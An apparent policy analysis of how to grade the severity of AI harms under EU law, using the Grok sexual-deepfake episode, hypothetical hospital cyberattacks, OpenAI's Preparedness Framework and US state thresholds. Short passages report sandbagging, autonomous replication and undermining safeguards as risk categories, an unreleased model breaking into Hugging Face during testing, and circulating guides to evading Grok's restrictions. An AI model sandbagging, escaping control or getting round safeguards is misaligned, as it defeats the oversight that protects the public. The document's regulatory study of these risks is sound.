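Grok, a chatbot from xAI, is built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could use a short text prompt to have it alter photographs of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users had Grok undress children, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them suffering physical harm. The people depicted also included women, celebrities and politicians, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

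Estimates of the volume vary. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Gadget Review's *EU Probe Targets Grok Over 3 Million Sexual Deepfakes* gives more than 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including over 23,000 that depicted children. The daily rates are closer than the totals, at least 200,000 images in the first estimate and more than 210,000 in the second.

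These figures count images, not victims. If users made an average of 10 images of each person, 1.8 million images would mean 180,000 victims, and an average of 100 would mean 18,000, but the harm is large in either case. The figures also do not isolate people in the EU, which an assessment "at Union level" would need. The table shows how an assessor might grade the episode on a scale of low, medium, high and very high.

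| Criterion | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | At least 1.8 million images in nine days, but no count of victims | High |
| Gravity for each person | Sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent, some of them children | Very high |
| Difficulty of reversal | Anyone can copy and repost an image | Very high |
| Speed | About 200,000 images a day | Very high |
| Cascading | X could spread the images further, but there is little evidence of a wider chain reaction | Medium |
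| Collective harm | Women may withdraw from public debate, though these estimates do not measure it | Medium, on weak evidence |
| Asymmetric impact | One user with one photograph can harm a stranger, but the total came from many users | Medium |
| Dependence on reach | The feature was part of a very large social network | High |
| Dependence on capability | Less advanced image models can also undress people | Low or unclear |

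Some later evidence supports the grade for reversal. Politis' *'X' Rated* reports that X eventually blocked all users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing or sexual situations, and that it said it had removed the sexualised images of children and banned the users involved. But in June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), citing a Wired investigation, reported that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's own website. Guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. The company had not cleared its own site after five months, so nobody can expect to retrieve the copies on other people's phones.

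Money would be a poor substitute for these grades. Clubic also reports that SpaceX, in its stock-market listing documents, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. This estimate of the company's possible costs depends on which victims sue, where they live and how good their lawyers are, so it is a weak measure of what happened to them.

An average would also mislead, because the images of children make up less than 1% of the 3 million. If an assessor gave them a 5 for gravity and gave every other image a 3, the average would be about 3.02, so the worst part of the harm would barely affect it. It is better to grade the images of children and adults separately and use the worse grade.

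### Whether the harm is specific to frontier models

A harm this severe may still not meet the "specific" condition, because image models far from the frontier can also produce sexualised deepfakes. On the level reading, a provider would have to show or rule out a significant increase over those older models.

The obvious argument for an increase is that Grok was easier to use, though much of that difference comes from the product rather than the model. A Grok user only had to write a sentence, whereas someone with an older tool might need to find it, install it and learn how it works. A fair comparison would estimate how much would change if the older model were behind the same button on the same social network.

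Suppose testers, using photographs of consenting adults, get a convincing result from the older model in 70 of 100 attempts and from the new one in 90. At 200,000 requests a day, the older model would produce 140,000 convincing images and the new one 180,000. The increase of 40,000 a day comes from the new model's greater capability. The other 140,000 come from releasing any competent image model to that many people without effective safeguards. A provider could argue that a 29% rise is not significant, and the Act gives no figure for what counts as significant.

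Grok's missing safeguards do not help to meet the condition either, because a missing guardrail is a business decision, not a capability. Vergnolle strongly criticises the company, arguing that the guardrails were "removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. But the Commission wants assessors to judge what a model can do before safeguards, so they would have to compare both models without them.

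The harm is severe on every core criterion, but the available evidence only weakly supports calling the risk "specific". As a signatory of the Code, xAI must still examine the risk as a candidate, because Appendix 1.1 names such images. It could then end the analysis by showing that older models do nearly as much. The broader presence reading would lead to a different result.

### The EU's response

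The DSA has no such condition, and the Commission used it first. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It also extended its December 2023 investigation to cover X's recommender systems, which choose the posts users see. The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised", exposing people in the EU to "serious harm", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The Commission did not order immediate measures, which heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* attributes to X's repeated attempts to adjust its filters.

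Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require X to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its services, as Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In her view, Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission had not announced a decision when she wrote in early December.

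X's reports did cover child sexual abuse material in general. One of them called it a "highly adversarial area", concluded that X's controls were managing it, and classed its spread as a "low risk item". In risk reports, a low rating after safeguards can describe either a minor harm or a terrible one that the company believes it has under control. If the company is wrong, the rating doesn't show how bad the result will be. An assessor should therefore record how severe the harm would be without safeguards and show this beside the final rating.

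The gap in X's reports also matters for the AI Act. Under recital 118, when a model is part of a very large platform, the regulator should presume that the provider has met the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption works only if the DSA assessment considers how the model and the platform make each other more dangerous. They treat Grok as a nearly perfect example of a risk from "model-platform integration", in which a model produces harmful material and a platform distributes it. For Grok, the presumption would rest on reports that left the model out.

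The EU also used the Digital Omnibus to add a ban on AI nudification tools to the AI Act. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Because a ban removes the need to grade the harm or compare models, it is a better fit for a practice that hardly anyone defends. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones. Her point about enforcement is fair, but the DSA's systemic-risk duties apply only to very large services, so small nudification websites have never had to write a risk report.

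### Grades and value choices

Words such as "high" and "serious" depend on a choice about what matters, even though they look like measurements. Two assessors can therefore rank the same harms differently without either making a technical error. One who gives most weight to the number of people affected will rank the slanted election answers above the unmasking of a few hundred dissidents, while one who gives most weight to the gravity of the harm will reverse the order.

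Palumbo's *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* argues that the DSA and the AI Act create a constitutional problem by leaving political choices about public interests to private companies, with the Commission as their only supervisor. Hacker and colleagues cite similar work by the legal scholar Rachel Griffin, who argues that turning broad values into concrete measures always involves normative choices. These criticisms are correct, but a company that didn't grade harms would still make the same choices when it decided how to spend its testing budget, and outsiders would find them harder to see.

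Disclosure matters most, and platforms have so far disclosed little about how they grade severity. ECNL reviewed three years of DSA reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The companies generally listed their criteria for severity but did not explain the measures or benchmarks they used to grade each risk. X, for example, sorts risks into three tiers without publishing the thresholds between them. A provider under the AI Act could do better with little effort by writing one or two examples next to each grade. For reversibility, "very high" might mean that no victim could return to their earlier position, as when an intimate image is published, and "low" might mean that a correction within a week would repair nearly all the damage.

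### Why scores for different rights do not add up

Grades are *ordinal*, meaning they give an order but no distances. A 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody knows by how much, or whether that gap is the same as the one between a 2 and a 3. Adding ordinal grades assumes all the gaps are equal.

Suppose risk A scores 5 for privacy and 1 for free expression, and risk B scores 3 for privacy and 4 for free expression. The totals are 6 and 7, so B looks worse. Now suppose that each step up the scale doubles the harm, so that the five grades stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Risk A then comes to 16 + 1 = 17 and risk B to 4 + 8 = 12, so A looks worse. The grades are the same in both cases, and the ranking changes only because of the assumed distances between them, which the scale does not define.

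Adding up scores for different rights raises a legal objection as well as a mathematical one. A total lets a good score on one right make up for a bad score on another, as if better protection of free expression could compensate people for the loss of their privacy. Courts do weigh rights against each other, but in a particular conflict and with reasons. ECNL criticises TikTok's 2025 report for giving fundamental rights as a group a single residual risk rating of "medium", so that readers could not tell which rights were most at risk.

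A provider can usually avoid combining everything into one number, because the Code requires a separate analysis of each systemic risk. To set priorities, the provider can first look for risks that are at least as bad as another on every criterion and worse on at least one. The Grok images of children, for instance, would rank above an equally widespread leak of email addresses whatever the weights, because they are graver and harder to reverse. When each risk is worse than the other on some criteria, as with risks A and B, the provider has to choose between them and explain the choice in words.

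### Whether two assessors would agree

Hacker and colleagues describe a "convergence problem" identified by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario. Computer scientists, lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each have good reasons to model a systemic risk differently, and neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to make them agree.

Sekwenz and colleagues tried to simulate such disagreement with a case they call "Undressed Without Consent", which resembles the Grok episode. They had an Anthropic language model work through their decision tree in the role of different institutions. In every role, the model rated the interference with children's rights at least 3 out of 5. Its ratings averaged 3.67 for human dignity and 3.83 for private life, both between "moderate" and "serious".

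The scores for non-discrimination covered most of the scale. The platform's compliance team gave a 2, the Commission and the national DSA regulator a 3, the academic researcher a 4 and the campaign group a 5. The compliance team tended to score every right lower than the others did, except freedom of expression. It also rated financial loss as "serious", while the regulator and the auditor rated it as minor, perhaps because the compliance team was thinking of the platform's losses rather than the victims'.

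Sekwenz and colleagues state that these results "cannot be considered empirical evidence". The caution is justified because a language model playing a compliance officer may only reproduce a common idea of how compliance officers behave. Real assessors could still easily make the same mistake about financial loss, so a scale should specify whose loss it measures.

Real DSA reports provide less direct evidence of inconsistency. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) covers 19 reports from 2023 and finds large differences in depth, rigour and transparency among both platforms and auditing firms. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) covers later reports from eight platforms. Regulators had given no guidance on method, and each platform reported risk in its own way, except Meta's Facebook and Instagram, which shared an approach. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, says consistent definitions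 and measures are urgently needed.

These reviews show that companies use different methods, which makes their grades hard to compare. The platforms also differ, so some variation in their results is legitimate. The reviews do not show how often two trained people using the same method and evidence would grade the same harm differently.

A provider could test its own scale with little effort by having two teams grade the same 20 risks independently. If they gave the same grade to 12, differed by one step on 5 and by two or more on 3, those last 3 would be worth discussing. The teams might have relied on different facts, which more research could settle, or they might have read "irreversible" differently, which a better example would fix. If they still disagreed after that, they would be disagreeing about values, and the provider's senior management would have to settle the disagreement and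 sign the reason for their decision.

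## Turning severity into scenarios, estimates and acceptance criteria

Grades help a provider rank its risks, but the Code also requires it to decide whether each risk is acceptable. According to Samwald and colleagues, the provider writes scenarios for each systemic risk, models how they could come about, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the results with criteria it has set in its safety framework and justifies its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. It must complete the whole process before placing the model on the market.

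### From a listed risk to a scenario

Measure 2.2 is a single sentence that requires "appropriate" scenarios for every identified risk and leaves their number and detail to the provider. Scenarios are needed because a term like "cyber offence" covers both an attack on one bank and an attack on a national power grid, so nobody can estimate its severity as a whole.

A usable scenario specifies who acts, what the model contributes, who is harmed and for how long. For the attacker, an assessor can borrow a definition that the Code uses to decide how well a provider must protect its model from theft. It describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

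Suppose such a group uses a new model to find an unknown flaw in patient-record software shared by 200 hospitals in four member states. Over one weekend, the group encrypts the records and demands a ransom. The hospitals cancel operations and divert ambulances for three weeks.

Each detail affects severity. If the group reached only one hospital, nearby hospitals could take the patients. If the hospitals had working backups, the disruption might last two days. The provider will therefore need several scenarios for the same risk, including milder and more probable ones. An assessment that contains only the worst case is easy to dismiss as far-fetched, but the most likely case can miss most of the danger if it is the only one included.

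### Modelling the path to harm

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which the Code's glossary defines as a structured way of specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Security specialists usually call this threat modelling. For example, the tests for biological weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, follow five stages of an attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model that helps with only one stage may add little danger if most attackers would still fail at one of the other four.

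A simple quantitative model assigns a number to each step and multiplies them. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Step in the hospital attack | Low | High | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 2 | Police and incident records |
| The model helps find a usable flaw | 10% | 25% | Tests of the model |
| The attack reaches all 200 hospitals before a repair | 25% | 25% | Past attacks on shared software |
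| The backups fail | 20% | 40% | Hospital audits |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.01 | 0.05 | Product of the rows above |

An expected number of attacks this small is almost equal to the yearly probability of an attack, so the result is 1–5% a year. Severity is a separate calculation. If three weeks of disruption cost each hospital €2.5–10 million, the total for 200 hospitals is €0.5–2 billion.

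Only one row of the table depends on tests of the model. The others concern criminals, software companies and hospitals, so a provider that employs only machine-learning researchers will need outside information to fill them in. The Code's list of suitable methods includes incident databases, expert panels and interviews with members of the public.

The same table can show whether the risk is specific to frontier models. If an older model finds a usable flaw only 2% of the time, the yearly probability falls to between 0.2% and 0.4%. The new model then makes the attack roughly 5 to 12 times as likely as the older one does.

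Multiplying the steps assumes they are independent, which is often wrong. A model that is better at finding flaws is probably also better at spreading an attack quickly. If the chance of reaching all 200 hospitals rose from 25% to 50%, the top of the range would double to 10% a year. An assessor should vary the steps together as well as one at a time.

### Three ways to write the estimate

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of both probability and severity. The estimate may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, and the Code gives three examples of acceptable formats. For the hospital attack, they might look like this:

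| Format | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Qualitative score | Critical |
| Qualitative matrix | Probability: unlikely. Impact: very high |
| Quantitative matrix | 1–5% a year × €0.5–2 billion of damage |

The qualitative score is the easiest to read but the hardest to check, because "critical" could describe either a rare disaster or a nearly certain wave of small frauds, which require different safeguards. A provider that uses a single word should also record the probability and the harm it combined to reach it.

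The qualitative matrix rates probability and severity separately, but its categories can be very wide. If "unlikely" means below 10% a year and "very high" means a loss above €100 million, a 9% chance of losing €5 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing €110 million fall in the same cell, although their expected yearly losses are €450 million and €110,000.

Multiplying the two low figures in the quantitative matrix gives an expected loss of €5 million a year, and multiplying the two high figures gives €100 million. These estimates help compare the risk with the cost of a safeguard, but they leave out a lot.

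Nobody would ever experience a loss of that size, because in most years the attack does not happen and costs nothing, and in a bad year it costs at least €500 million. A hundred small attacks a year at €375,000 each would cost €37.5 million, well inside the range, but they would not close a region's hospitals. The yearly figure also makes the attack seem less likely than it is. Over five years, a 1–5% yearly chance becomes a chance of about 5–23%.

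The figure also excludes harm to patients, unless the assessor has put a price on their lives. Some will die or become disabled because their treatment was delayed. If the group also publishes the records, thousands of people will permanently lose control of their medical histories. Reporting these harms alongside the financial loss is clearer than converting them into euros.

The range may also be too narrow. A further 0.5% chance of a €20 billion attack that spread beyond hospitals would add €100 million to the expected loss and double the top of the range. Extreme cases like this can dominate an estimate, and there is the least evidence about them.

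The figure also includes the loss expected with the older model, which is €1–8 million by the same calculation. The new model adds the difference, roughly €4–92 million.

The Code accepts "other adequate formats", so an estimate need not be in money. For the slanted election answers, it might be a 95–99% probability of 5–18 million such answers a month. This shows how much people are exposed to, but the assessor must still explain how the exposure affects them.

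### How severity drops out of the tiers

Measure 4.1 bases its risk levels on what a model can do rather than on harm. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define these levels, called systemic risk tiers, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The provider may also include risk estimates or other measures in a tier's definition.

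Capabilities are a good basis for tiers because a provider can test them before release, while the harm may be years away and may never happen. The AI Office can also rerun a test, which it can't do with an expert's guess about criminals. Tiers also help with planning, since the provider's safety framework has to describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the provider's models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far.

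The disadvantage is that a provider can estimate severity carefully and then never use the result. For example, a tier defined as "finds and exploits an unknown flaw in at least 10 of 40 test systems" leaves out the 200 hospitals. If the record software later spreads to 600 hospitals, the possible damage triples to between €1.5 billion and €6 billion, but the model's score stays the same. Two models could also reach the same tier by each passing 10 tests, even if one broke into office calendars and the other into hospital systems.

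A provider can keep the connection by writing the harm each tier stands for next to that tier. The hospital example might look like this.

| Tier | Measurable capability | Harm it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploits known flaws in unrepaired test copies of hospital software | One hospital disrupted for days, at a cost of up to €10 million |
| 2 | Finds and exploits an unknown flaw in such software in at least 1 of 10 attempts, with expert guidance | 200 hospitals disrupted for three weeks, at a cost of €0.5–2 billion and some lives |
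| 3 | Does the same without guidance, and also for power and payment systems | Several essential services fail together, at a cost well above €2 billion and many lives |

The last column should include a date and a short list of assumptions, such as the number of hospitals and the state of their backups. When an assumption changes, the provider should revise the tier even if no new model exists. The test should also resemble the scenario, so if tier 2 represents an attack on hospitals, most of the test systems should look like hospital systems.

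The AI Office can use Measure 4.1 to ask for this. The measure requires the provider to justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. A score alone is not enough, because the reader needs to know what would happen if the provider had set the tier too high.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI, which has signed the Code, similarly pairs its tiers with harms. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability and gives each a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

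| Capability | Tier | What the model can do | Harm OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | Give novices meaningful help in making known threats | More likely and more frequent terrorist attacks |
| Biological and chemical | Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people | Possibly millions of deaths |
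| Cybersecurity | High | Automate whole attacks on fairly well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Develop exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or run new kinds of attack from a general goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |
| AI self-improvement | High | Match a capable mid-career research engineer for every OpenAI researcher | AI research may start to accelerate |
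| AI self-improvement | Critical | Fully automate AI research | New risks appear faster than oversight can handle them |

The pairing is useful, but only one row states how large the harm would be. The High tier for biology mainly describes an increase in probability, because known agents become easier to make and attacks become more frequent. The High tier for cybersecurity describes the volume of attacks but not the damage they would do. The self-improvement rows describe a faster rate of change, which could lead to many different harms. All the rows rely on one general definition of severe harm, which gives figures for casualties and economic damage. The framework does not separately estimate how far each tier exceeds those figures.

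OpenAI also specifies what to compare a new model with, which Article 3(65) leaves open. It measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline shows how risk accumulates over several releases, which comparison with only the previous release can miss. If each of five releases raised a risk by 20%, every step would look modest, but the total increase would be about 150%. However, a 2021 baseline is less suited to the Act's "specific" condition, because it also counts help that older, less advanced chatbots already give.

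In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had placed in a Critical tier. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing the individual steps. This description closely follows the wording of the threshold. A security specialist can learn a lot about the model from it, but a hospital manager would still have to work out what it means for hospitals. Under the Code, the provider of such a model has to work out those consequences too, because Measure 3.4 requires a severity estimate whichever tier the model is in.

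The thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

### Manipulation and the risks beyond the four

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from its categories, so it omits one of the Code's specified risks. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and it monitors for influence campaigns under other policies.

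The result follows from OpenAI's criteria for choosing which categories of risk to track. A category must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of trust in elections would be unlikely to meet the last criterion, and its severity is hard to express in deaths or dollars. The criteria suit sudden disasters, and a company may reasonably devote a policy to them.

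That policy does not meet the EU's requirements, because a signatory must define measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks. It may use other acceptance criteria only for risks outside those four. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the Code and with a Californian law on frontier AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how the company manages the most serious risks, but it does not contain the rules OpenAI needs to meet its EU obligations on manipulation.

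A provider could set a tier for manipulation, but this example shows even more clearly why capability is not enough. Suppose a controlled study finds that a model's slanted answers change the minds of 12 readers in 100, and the provider sets a tier at 10 in 100. If 4,800 people a month see a slanted answer, as with the small chatbot in the earlier example, about 580 change their minds. If 9.6 million see one, as with the large chatbot, about 1.15 million do. Both models are in the same tier, which the provider could fix by including the number of users in the tier's definition. The Code permits this as an additional metric.

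OpenAI's categories also differ from the Code's on other risks. The Code includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its CBRN category, but OpenAI places them among its "Research Categories", which receive further study and have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI says this is partly because much of the relevant information is classified. The Research Categories also include several abilities connected with loss of control, such as autonomous replication, undermining safeguards and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI sensibly plans to respond to sandbagging by either finding a way of testing that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper limit for what the model can do.

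For risks beyond the four, the Code lets a provider choose a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. This helps with discrimination, which depends more on how a model behaves than on how capable it is. A provider might decide that errors in recruitment are acceptable only if no group's rate of wrongful rejection exceeds another's by more than one percentage point. This criterion is measurable and close to the harm itself. OpenAI mentions its work on preventing bias in its products as part of its wider safety efforts, outside the Preparedness Framework, so that document contains no acceptance criterion for bias.

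Companies borrow from each other when they write these policies. OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for its own reports on capabilities and safeguards, and says that Meta's framework informed its five criteria for choosing what to track. Meta has not signed the Code, but its ideas have shaped the policy of OpenAI, which has. This borrowing can spread a narrow idea of severity as easily as it spreads good practice. The Code reinforces this by defining "best practice" as whatever providers of these models generally accept as best, although its usual standard is the state of the art, which must go further.

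Evaluation results may not be comparable even when providers use similar categories. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers' biological risk evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that evaluations have focused on standard public releases and paid less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, which might give selected customers a version with fewer restrictions. A provider that assigned one severity estimate to the whole model could miss this difference, since the restricted and trusted versions may belong to different scenarios.

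### What benchmarks can show about harm

A measurable tier needs a test, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines how far benchmarks can identify dangerous models. Vanschoren wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

He starts from the view that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk. A model can be below the frontier on tests of general intelligence and still help with a cyberattack, because those tests do not measure that behaviour. He therefore recommends combining capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs. To limit costs, he would reserve the most demanding tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields.

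Safety benchmarks are numerous but uneven. One survey that Vanschoren cites lists 144 evaluations, on subjects from social bias to power-seeking. Many test only a very narrow point, and many include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Cybersecurity testing is fairly mature and covers both offensive skills and a model's tendency to misuse the tools it controls. Tests for harmful manipulation are still at an early stage, although the Code requires every signatory to measure that risk.

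Even with more questions, fixed tests may also miss unforeseen behaviour, and skilled attackers may find ways around the refusals that a test has recorded. Vanschoren regards red-teaming (adversarial testing by human experts) as indispensable alongside benchmarks.

His study concerns which models should count as having systemic risk, so it does not convert scores into amounts of harm. That conversion is difficult because a benchmark normally describes one step in a longer path. In the hospital example, a test could show that the chance of finding a usable flaw had risen from 10% to 25%. If the other steps stayed the same, the attack would be two and a half times as likely, but its severity would not change, because the number of hospitals affected and the length of the disruption do not depend on the score.

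A benchmark score can affect the assessment of severity when it shows that a new kind of scenario has become possible. For example, if a model solves a test involving three connected networks, it may be realistic for an attacker to disable hospitals and their electricity supply together. The provider then needs a new scenario with a new estimate. Benchmarks are more useful for prompting providers to reconsider their scenarios than for measuring damage directly.

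Averages need care for the same reason. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, the severity of the risk depends on the 1% it answers. Ten failures in 1,000 could be ten recipes for fireworks or ten steps in making a nerve agent. A provider can address this by publishing a separate score for each scenario and having specialists read the failures.

### Deciding what is acceptable

Under the Code, the provider writes and justifies its own criteria for accepting a risk, and applies them with a safety margin. The Code does not set a level of harm at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for three uncertainties: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the assessment may have underestimated the model's capabilities, and the safeguards may fail.

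Suppose the provider decides that an attack causing more than €500 million of damage must have a probability of no more than 0.5% a year. Without safeguards, the hospital attack has a probability of 1–5%. If safeguards stop 90% of attempts, this falls to 0.1–0.5%. The top of that range meets the criterion with no margin. If attackers found a trick that got half of the blocked attempts through, the probability would rise to 0.55–2.75%. The provider needs stronger safeguards, or evidence that such a trick is unlikely to last.

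A margin can also apply to the capability test, because outsiders often get more from a model than its developer did, for instance by giving it better tools. For example, a tier might begin at 10 solved tasks and the model might solve 8. If past experience suggests that outsiders could raise that result by 25–50%, to 10–12 tasks, the provider should treat the tier as reached. OpenAI similarly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

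OpenAI's recent experience supports a generous margin. Constantin reports that one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A margin based only on small errors in test scores would not have covered this mistake. A provider that misjudges a model's ability will also choose the wrong scenario.

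Severity should influence the size of the margin. An error of two tasks matters much more if the tier stands for many deaths than if it stands for one disrupted hospital. The Code allows for this by requiring that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but a provider cannot apply that requirement if its tiers no longer correspond to harm.

A more questionable adjustment in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. This has some logic, because a model adds less danger when attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But the hospitals are no safer after the rival's release, and the Code allows a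 signatory to proceed only if the risks from its own model are acceptable. OpenAI would have to show that they still were, not just that the other developer's model was worse.

The Code also gives providers lighter duties, such as fewer updates to their reports, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model can qualify if it creates no materially different scenario, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible differences, and has no other known feature that would materially increase the risk. Any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided that the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable, even if nobody has ever estimated how severe its harms could be.

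Finally, the provider has to judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. Looking for shared causes of failure is better than adding up the grades, which would be a mistake for the same reasons as adding up scores for different rights. For example, if the assessments of cyberattack and biological attack rely on the same filter to block dangerous requests, one way around that filter could make both risks unacceptable at once.

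If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps before continuing. It may also have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

### Defending the decision

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to give a detailed justification, including safety margins, for why the risks are acceptable. The provider must also describe how it reached that decision and whether outsiders influenced it. Elsewhere, the report must give the risk estimates and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. This comparison prevents the problem with X's "low risk" rating, which left unclear whether the harm was minor or merely under control.

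One further requirement is especially helpful for severity. The provider must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the hospital attack, a thin version would mention only the model, such as an increase in its test score. A good one would include changes in the world:

- the software spreads to more than 300 hospitals;
- a new way around the safeguards works for more than a week;
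- customers connect the model to tools that let it run attacks unaided;
- an audit finds that more than 40% of hospital backups fail.

If one of these conditions occurs, the provider has to update the report. The list reconnects the tier to the harm because it makes the number of hospitals part of the decision.

The AI Office can also check whether the tests support the scenario. The provider must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. From five samples, the Office can see whether a test called "attacks on critical infrastructure" contains anything like a hospital network, though so few will not reveal a rare failure.

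Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that such evidence still doesn't show how safety assessments depend on decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She points out that providers partly set these criteria themselves and do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing how providers should make them.

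Her criticism is fair about acceptance levels, since one provider may set its level at 0.5% a year and another at 2% without either breaking the Code. It is less fair about disclosure, because Measures 4.1 and 7.2 already require signatories to justify their criteria and explain how they decided to proceed. However, the Code has no common format that would let the Office compare the two figures.

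Who makes these choices also matters. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the Code's Commitment 8 on this subject and offers a checklist for providers. It covers four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work, but it does not address where to set a tier.

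Under the Code, a larger provider can be presumed to have allocated these roles properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management is not also responsible for research or products. For the hospital attack, the head of product could propose that 0.5% a year is acceptable, but a different executive would check the estimate, and a committee of the board would oversee both.

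## How the assessment differs from one based on deaths or costs

A provider that sells a model in both Europe and the United States may have to judge the same attack on a hospital under two kinds of rule. The AI Act requires the provider to explain why the harm is significant. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead set numerical thresholds for people killed or injured and for property loss. OpenAI's safety policy also sets a harm threshold, but a much higher one.

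### The current thresholds

California acted first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, makes large developers publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

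- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A high death toll is therefore not enough on its own. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Property can be intangible, but a fall in share value does not count.

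New York's law originally had a different figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes "critical harms" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The state amended the law in 2026, so descriptions that use 100 are out of date. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement, the three kinds of conduct and the exclusions.

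The governor of Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026 that also requires independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two laws. The amended New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

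All three states also use thresholds to determine which models and developers their laws cover. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's figure, and apply the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

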